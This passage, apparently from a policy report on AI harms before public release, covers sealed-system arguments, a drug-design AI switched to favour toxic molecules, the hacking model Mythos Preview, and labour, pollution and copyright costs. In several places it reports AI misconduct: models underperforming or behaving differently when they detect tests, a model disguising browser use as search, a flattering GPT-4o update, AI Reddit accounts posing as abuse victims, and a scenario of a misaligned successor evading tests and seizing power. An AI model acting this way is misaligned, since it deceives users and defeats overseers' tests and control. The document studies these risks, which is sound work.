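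### Chalmers on watching a sealed system

A model's results can have effects even if nobody steals the model. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered building an advanced AI inside a simulated world and letting nothing in or out until people knew it was safe. If the seal were perfect, nobody could observe the system, so there would be little point in building it. But once people can observe the system, it can affect the world by changing what they do.

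Chalmers was thinking mainly of machines far more intelligent than people, which might talk their observers into letting them out. His argument also applies to less intelligent machines and to machines without goals, because a correct answer to a useful question is enough to change what the reader does next.

The argument is limited because it covers effects of any kind, whether good, bad or trivial, and doesn't estimate their size. People can also narrow the channel, for example by asking the model only yes-or-no questions. But a developer builds a frontier model to get a lot of useful information out of it, so it has little reason to accept such a narrow channel. Even a developer that confined a model perfectly could still publish whatever the model produced.

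### The drug-design experiment of 2022

One experiment produced results so dangerous that the researchers kept them private. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, describes the work, which was done at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company used an AI system in-house to propose molecules that might become medicines, and the system normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that passed the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

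The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is a prediction, and some of the predictions are probably wrong. They also left the list of molecules out of the paper. The software didn't help with making a substance or handling it safely, and a person who wanted a weapon would still have to do both, so the experiment doesn't show that AI makes chemical weapons easy to produce.

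It does show how small a dangerous result can be. At 50 characters per molecule, the whole list would take up about two megabytes, small enough to email. A guard who prevented the theft of the software could easily miss the list. The system was also specialised, and its users had intended it only for medicine. They had given little thought to misuse before the conference invited them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

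Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, according to The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*. Anthropic didn't design it for hacking. Before announcing the model, the company had already used it internally to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

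Partners got the model through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give them a head start on attackers. Konrad (2026) reports that more than 40 companies took part, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, with $100 million in credits to spend on the model.

The project changed software that ordinary people use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repaired 271 flaws found with Mythos, Fortune reported. Anyone who has since updated Firefox has benefited from a model they were never able to try. But attackers can locate a repaired flaw by comparing the old version with the new one, so people who update late may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

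The findings also alarmed institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) describes an administration trying to deal with the risks of a tool the public couldn't use, and security researchers at Mozilla who felt "vertigo" when they saw its results. By one account, Mythos later got into classified American systems within hours during a test. The Next Web (2026) notes that people disagree about what that result means because the exercise was authorised. AISI rated the model well above any it had previously tested for its ability to attack computers.

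Some of the alarm may have come from how Anthropic presented the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that critics often fault AI companies for ominous statements about their own products. The Firefox repairs are better evidence because an outside organisation checked the flaws and decided they were worth fixing.

### A proof from an internal model

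In early October 2026, a proof by an internal Anthropic model overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had built on for decades. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which the textbook method solves in about n² steps for n numbers. The second concerns APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which the standard method solves in about n³ steps for n points. Many researchers assumed no method could lower either exponent, even slightly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives methods that lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

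The model found the proof while an Anthropic employee was using it to study open problems in the theory of cryptography. The employee had asked it to check and improve some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard to solve. The model instead developed a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens (pieces of text) without any human input.

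The new algorithm multiplies a table of numbers with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns, when only some of the N² entries in the answer matter. Suppose N²/√D of them do. Computing each of these separately takes about N²√D steps, and the older fast methods for computing the whole table take about N². If D is small enough compared with N, the new algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one for each entry in the full table.

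A better way to multiply tables solves the other problems through "reductions", procedures for turning one problem into another. Researchers had built many of them to argue that if 3SUM was hard, other problems must be hard too. The same reductions now turn a faster algorithm for one problem into faster algorithms for others, so the proof refuted several further assumptions at once. It also removed the support for some earlier results, such as other researchers' argument that a method for updating "attention", a calculation inside language models, was the best possible. In some cases that claim now needs a new assumption.

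The immediate practical effect is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by about 1%, and the extra work in each step would probably outweigh that saving. Everyday encryption doesn't depend on these problems. But the model found the algorithm while working on cryptography, and the same kind of session could presumably produce an attack on a code that people use.

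Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it, and after they had finished writing, an internal model checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Nine days after the paper became public, Karingula and Lovett (2026), who had used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications, published a simpler proof in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, solved 3SUM by a different route and refuted another family of assumptions. None of them needed access to Anthropic's model, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn the idea, just as Meta could not withdraw LLaMA.

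### Whether each publication is a small deployment

People who think harm begins with use can reply that people decided whether and how to release each of these results. Urbina's group kept its list private, Anthropic chose which companies to tell about the flaws, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams took full responsibility for their paper. On this view, each publication is a small deployment, and a model whose results stay in the laboratory remains harmless.

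This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible. A publisher can weigh each result separately, whereas a developer that releases a model has to accept whatever its users do with it. There are also existing customs for handling dangerous findings. Security researchers, for example, normally report a flaw to the program's maker and allow time for a fix before telling the public.

This defence of the laboratory greatly weakens the original claim that society is safe as long as the developer doesn't release the system. The developer must now also judge correctly everything the system produces, which is a much larger task. Two experts had weeks to understand a single algorithm. If one person needed a day to assess each of the 10,000 flaws from Mythos Preview's first weeks with partners, the work would take about 40 years. Lean can take over part of the checking for mathematics by establishing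 that a proof is correct, but someone would still have to judge whether publishing it is wise.

Information can also leave the laboratory without anyone deciding to publish it. The documents about Mythos got out by mistake, and Cathedral's agents read staff messages that nobody had meant to share. An employee can use a result without publishing it. For example, someone who learned of an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software from an internal model could break into the bank's systems, even though the developer had released neither the model nor the finding.

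Calling publication a deployment also obscures the fact that a developer can suspend a harmful service but cannot withdraw a published proof. In that respect, publishing a result is closer to releasing a model's weights, though a single result usually gives its readers much less power. The law may not treat publication as a release. A rule requiring approval before a company offered a model to customers would not have applied to the list of molecules, the flaws that Anthropic reported from its own use of Mythos, or the proof.

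## Harm done by building and testing

Unlike theft and publication, building a model can hurt people even if nothing leaves the laboratory. Developers burn fuel to run their computers, pay people to read disturbing text, copy authors' work and sometimes test systems on members of the public. These harms don't require a finished product or a model that misbehaves, as the agents in the hacking tests did.

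### Gas turbines near Memphis

Training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity, and people who live beside the power source breathe its exhaust. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it. xAI therefore ran portable gas turbines just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi.

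In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed the turbines without air permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At least 27 turbines were there by April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form smog. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP.

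The plant kept growing after the lawsuit began. Mississippi's environmental regulator counted 46 temporary turbines in May and 69 by July. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives emissions estimates from between those counts, when there were 59. xAI's data implied about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and an outside analyst estimated 5,300, compared with 3,921 from Tennessee's largest coal plant. If the turbines ran constantly, they would also emit an estimated 7 or 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, compared with 9.4 million for the coal plant.

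xAI's defence is that it had official approval. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency restated its position that such machines do need them, as Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports. A federal judge, Debra Brown, rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case on 19 October and xAI's own attempt on 30 October. She held that the plant is not a "mobile source" exempt from permits. Neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law. Meanwhile the state has given xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines on the site and a timetable for removing the temporary ones, some of which may stay into 2027.

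The court could fine xAI up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If it counted 27 turbines as 27 violations, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or at least $13.6 million a day for 495 megawatts. A company could therefore prefer paying the maximum fine to waiting for the grid, though a court can also order it to stop running the turbines.

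### What the air measurements found

Wind and distance dilute emissions before people breathe them in. Researchers at the University of Memphis published their findings on Colossus 1, xAI's first site in the city, in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They modelled how the exhaust would spread to two neighbourhoods, the nearer one two and a half miles away. They expected fine particles, which can cause lung and heart disease, to rise by about 1% in an area where levels already exceeded the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change, and two days of measurements on the ground agreed closely with the model.

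At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee did another analysis, using satellite data on nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides. They found that the average concentration had risen by 3% since June 2024, but peak concentrations right around the data centre had risen by 79%. This result and the earlier one can both be correct, since they mostly concern different pollutants, and a short peak beside the turbines may hardly affect the average a few miles away. The peak may matter more for someone with asthma who lives next to the site.

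The Memphis studies don't cover Southaven, where the plant is much larger. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near it, put up three air monitors. Over four months, fine particles around her house exceeded the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but the monitors couldn't measure how much came from the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP, a party to the legal dispute, cites a modelling study that forecasts tens of millions of dollars in health damage from the 41 permanent turbines.

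Noise is easier to trace. An acoustics firm reported in March that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background noise in a quiet suburb. Logsdon's children say it keeps them awake, and residents have filed a separate lawsuit over lost sleep and falling property values. The city's mayor expects more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for local government and schools, but the households nearest the plant bear most of the harm.

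### How developers divide their computing

Developers also use data centres to answer users' questions, so only part of this pollution comes from development. The share varies widely between developers. Wu and colleagues reported on Meta's computing in *Sustainable AI* in 2022, and Patterson and colleagues reported on Google's that year. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split between development and use from press reports about its spending.

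| Developer | Period | Building and experiments | Serving users | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2019 to 2021 | 40% | 60% | Energy for machine learning |
| Meta | About 2021 | 30% | 70% | Power capacity for AI |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 70% | About 30% | Spending on computing |

Google and Meta mostly ran models inside products that already had billions of users, such as search and social media feeds. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. Epoch AI thinks most of the $5 billion went to experiments, not to the final training of models that OpenAI released.

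These figures are old for such a fast-changing industry. Far more people use chatbots now, which raises the share that goes to serving users. But developers also run many more agents for their own research, and engineers may count that work as running models, although it is part of development.

Development would account for about 1,300 of Southaven's 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if xAI's division matched Meta's, and about 3,100 if it matched OpenAI's. xAI's real division could fall outside that range. Even the lower figure is a third of what the coal plant emits.

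### People who label disturbing material

To teach a system to recognise abuse, a developer needs examples of it, and somebody has to read and label them. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that in late 2021 OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to do this work. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled passages that described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide, some in graphic detail. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

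All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. Sama ended the work in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The workers would have read the same passages even if OpenAI had decided never to release it.

Four interviews can't establish how common such injuries are. There is more medical evidence about a similar job, removing harmful posts from Facebook. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist in Nairobi, examined 144 former moderators for a lawsuit and diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in about 81% of them. People who join a lawsuit are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, so the rate among all moderators is probably lower. These moderators also worked on a service already in use, so their injuries count as deployment harm, although the task was much like labelling.

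### Copied books

Developers train language models on vast numbers of copyrighted works, usually without asking the authors. Several authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the case is relevant here because Judge William Alsup examined the copying separately from anything the finished model wrote. In June 2025 he ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning that copyright law permitted it without the authors' consent. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he ruled that fair use did not cover keeping those in a permanent collection.

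Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July. The list of books is much shorter than seven million, partly because the collection contained duplicates and partly because only works with a registered copyright qualified. Many authors whose books Anthropic downloaded will therefore receive nothing.

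The claim that Anthropic paid to settle concerned how it had acquired and kept its library, so the claim would have been just as strong if Anthropic had never released Claude. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users illegal copies of their books.

Authors also fear that cheap machine-written books will take their readers. In a case against Meta two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the authors had offered too little evidence. But he thought that such competition would often make training illegal. The competition requires people to use the model, so withholding release would largely prevent it. The law is unsettled, and a court that accepted Chhabria's reasoning could find the same copying lawful or unlawful depending on what the developer did with the model afterwards.

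### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Researchers sometimes test systems on people who don't know they are taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

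According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and it appeared under an invented user's name.

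*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports these results:

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People, for comparison | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI's claimed rate is therefore three to six times the human rate. But the team commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that users later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas in those 478. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments, including replies within a discussion.

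A larger problem is that the AI could lie about who it was. Its accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These stories, rather than better arguments, may explain some of the effect. Profiling users, the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference, since the two results, 18% and 17%, are well within each other's margin of error.

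The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the study, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Its ethics committee had earlier advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

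Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish the results or use the data again. The university announced an investigation and a stricter review process.

Nobody has measured the harm. No one reported a physical injury, and many users may have lost only time. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said that researchers have to inform participants of the risks even when they are low. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating with people.

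The models behind the replies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already commercially available, so this was partly a harmful use of released products. But the team had built an experimental system around them that it never offered to anyone. OpenAI had tested its own models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of material from the same forum, so it did not deceive any members. The Zurich team posted on the live forum because a downloaded copy can't show how a real conversation develops.

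### A test car on a public road

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. It had not been designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

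Uber switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving and relied on a safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

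Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020, before the system had become a finished product. Herzberg's death was therefore a harm of testing, and she had not agreed to take part. Engineers can first try a car on a closed track, much as AI developers use a sandbox, but at some point they want to know how it copes with ordinary traffic, and a test on public roads is no longer confined.

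### Whether these costs belong to deployment

Someone who thinks harm comes from applications can object that developers accept these harms only because they hope to sell something. xAI would not have paid for dozens of turbines without expecting customers for what they power. On this view, the pollution is a harm of deployment that happens in advance, and counting it under development confuses when a harm happens with why it happens.

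The objection is right about motives, because if no developer could ever release a model, investors would supply far less money and there would be fewer turbines. But developers usually decide whether to release a model they have already trained. By then the turbines have burned the gas, the workers have read the passages and the company has copied the books. Withholding the model prevents only the further harm of running it for users.

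Uncertainty about release may not prevent much building either. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and would earn $3 billion if released. The developer can expect to earn $2.7 billion if the chance of release is 90% and $1.5 billion if it is 50%. Both amounts exceed the cost, so it would build the model in either case. It would decide not to build only if the chance fell below one in three. If using the model internally were worth another $400 million regardless of release, it would build unless the chance fell below one in five.

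A developer that withholds a model can still use the computers to train the next one or rent them out. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed a deal to sell Anthropic capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 for $1.25 billion a month, so the turbines in Southaven could keep running even if Grok had no users.

The objection is most convincing for the labelling in Kenya, since OpenAI wanted filters mainly to make a product fit for the public. A developer that planned to keep its model in-house might have paid for less of that work. The objection is least convincing for the Zurich experiment, which was not meant to produce a product. Training also uses electricity when a developer doesn't intend to sell the model, as with the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

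## What is lost when release is withheld

Withholding a model after training it does not undo any harm done in building it. Outsiders lose the model's benefits and the chance to learn how it affects its users. Some harms appear only when many people rely on a system, so if the developer releases the model later, withholding it may only have delayed their discovery.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general problem the "dilemma of control". A technology is cheap to change early on, before anyone knows which changes would prevent harm. By the time the harms are obvious, other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

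Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then it was hard to change anything. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a more recent legal restatement of the problem, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. While an AI system is confined, it is in the same position as the 1908 car. Its developer can change almost anything about it but has little evidence of what needs changing.

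Collingridge advised making decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply, because he did not expect better predictions to solve the problem. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy also thinks ignorance is rarely total. A company planning an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than a carmaker in 1908, and the developer of a new chatbot likewise has years of experience with earlier ones. Determining how much developers can learn in the laboratory before release therefore requires evidence.

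### What tests before release miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the real world. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer using shortcuts. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability when tested. In one medical study, models that did well on tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

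In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, passed its checks but behaved badly once people used it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

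The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. It reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

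This case is mixed evidence for gradual release. Wide use revealed the fault within days, and OpenAI says it also learned how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But a test for flattery might have caught the fault without exposing users to it, and OpenAI has since added one. The trial with real users failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More users would not have fixed that. OpenAI did benefit from having made a decision that was easy to correct, much as Collingridge advised.

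OpenAI has since tried to make its laboratory tests more like real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the team counted the same behaviours in real conversations and compared the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

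In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, which is the error when it predicts 10 cases in 100,000 and there are 15, or the reverse. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that provoked bad replies in the past, was right 54% of the time on the same behaviours, barely better than chance.

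For GPT-5.4, the simulation worked about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many of the rates hardly changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

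Realism matters partly because models can recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from either real or simulated use. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test would therefore have less opportunity to hide its bad behaviour in a simulation.

Rare failures remain a problem. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million simulated conversations is

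1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the public then had a billion conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

The method also needs conversations from an earlier release. A developer with no public users could borrow some, but when the researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The error might be larger still for another company's models. A developer could also use staff conversations, as OpenAI has done to predict how its coding agents will behave internally. But employees are unlikely to ask a model the things the public does, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Even a perfect simulation of a model's next reply would not show what the user does after reading it, or how a school changes when most of its pupils use the model.

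### GPT-2 and the case for gradual release

In 2019 OpenAI tried to learn from the use of its language model GPT-2 by releasing it in stages. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". In February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. A medium version followed in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that this left time between releases to study risks and benefits.

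The pauses produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the medium, large and full versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small gain between the large and full versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full one. Another group showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low to rely on alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

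Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and some objected that they couldn't check its work, according to CSET. Etzioni, who advocates regulating applications, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". People working on AI policy mostly approved. Several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

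The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the caution was needed, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can learn about a large model by releasing a smaller one. In August 2019, OpenAI argued that staged release, combined with sharing models with research partners, would probably become a foundation of responsible publication. Similarly, it later argued from the GPT-4o update that tests can cover known dangers, while real use helps a developer spot subtler ones.

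This reasoning works less well when a larger model can do something that no smaller version can. Studying a small model that can't break into an operating system reveals little about a large one that can. OpenAI also released each stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could have held back the next stage but not withdrawn the versions it had already released.

### The argument against delaying only public release

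*Beware delaying public deployment*, the 2026 essay mentioned earlier, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It is about two catastrophes: an AI system that takes power for goals no human has, and one that takes power for a few people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before releasing a very capable model, its developer will use it internally to automate AI research and build a successor.
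2. The goals of the model that does this research will largely determine the goals of its successors.
3. If those goals are bad, people probably won't stop the release of a successor powerful enough to take over. It may appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competitors will put pressure on its developer to release it.
4. The time to intervene is therefore before or during internal deployment, even if the catastrophe comes after public release.
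5. Delaying only public release leaves the internal research untouched and widens the gap between what insiders and the public can use.
6. A wider gap gives society less time to understand AI and react to it, concentrates power, and deprives outsiders of tools for safety research and better public decisions.
7. Developers and governments should therefore not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

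*AI 2027*, for example, describes a scenario in which an internal system fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. A descendant kills off humanity in 2030, long after refusing a release could have prevented it.

The first four premises depend on forecasts of full automation and of models passing on bad goals, neither of which anyone has yet observed. A reader who finds these forecasts unlikely can still accept the fifth and sixth premises, because a gap between insiders and the public has drawbacks even if every model behaves well. One reader of the essay objected, guessing that a takeover is much more likely to start from an internal model than from a public one. If so, delaying public release would protect people even less than the essay suggests.

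America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Part of this delay is ordinary preparation, since staff need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. The Institute thinks limited releases are probably widening the gap. Two of the delays the essay cites were fairly short, however. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and GPT-5.6 opened to the public on 9 July, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

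The essay concedes that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because public use also helps people understand the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. Biology may favour attackers more than hacking does, though a developer can more easily make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders. The author even thinks the best protection against misuse might be never to release a frontier model, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. That would be expensive and take discipline, and society could be unprepared if public models later became much more capable all at once.

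The essay calls the effect on rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Other developers can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage, which the leader might otherwise use to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this and says that filters against such uses might help. The author also acknowledges that delaying public release could be a first step towards delaying internal deployment, and is "far from confident" about the conclusion.

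### Time for defenders

People who favour holding models back have a more immediate reason than takeover, which is that a delay lets defenders repair flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also accepts that the public can't have models like Mythos as soon as they are ready.

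How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers could exploit 10,000 flaws and a delay gives defenders six months to repair them. If defenders repair 1,500 a month, 1,000 flaws remain when the model becomes public, but if they repair only 300 a month, 8,200 remain.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that controlling access draws money and attention away from repairs. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency by $700 million for 2027. No single developer controls how long a restriction keeps similar capabilities from the public. The Center cites an estimate that downloadable models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that held for hacking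 ability, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

The other argument for waiting is that a developer can't undo a download, but can still release a withheld model later. Suppose that society would lose 3 units of benefit by waiting three months, and that there is a 10% chance the model has a serious hidden danger. If the model is a download and the danger would cause 100 units of harm, the expected harm from immediate release is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so waiting is better. If the model is a service that its developer can close after only 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so immediate release is better.

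This comparison assumes that three months of further testing would find the danger. If only wide use could reveal it, the developer would lose the 3 units and then face the same gamble, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Closing a service doesn't undo everything, because a hacker would still know about any security flaws the model had already found. The AI Futures Project could add that waiting is not fully reversible if the withheld model spends those months building its successor.

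Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, defends a version of delay in a working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people who already exist, the best course under many assumptions is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project's objection would have little force if the finished system were only tested during the pause, but if it did research in the meantime, the pause would come too late by the project's account.

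### Three ways of holding a model back

| What the developer does | What continues | Who gains experience of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds public release only | Internal research, including work on successors | Staff |
| Withholds internal deployment too | Testing, and storage of weights that someone could steal | Testers |
| Gives the model a limited release | Internal research and selected partners' work | Staff and partners |

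Withholding a model from the public while still using it internally keeps outsiders from misusing it and slows rivals who would have learned from it. It does not reduce the risks of internal deployment, and may increase them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A developer that loses those sales has more reason to recover the cost by using the model internally.

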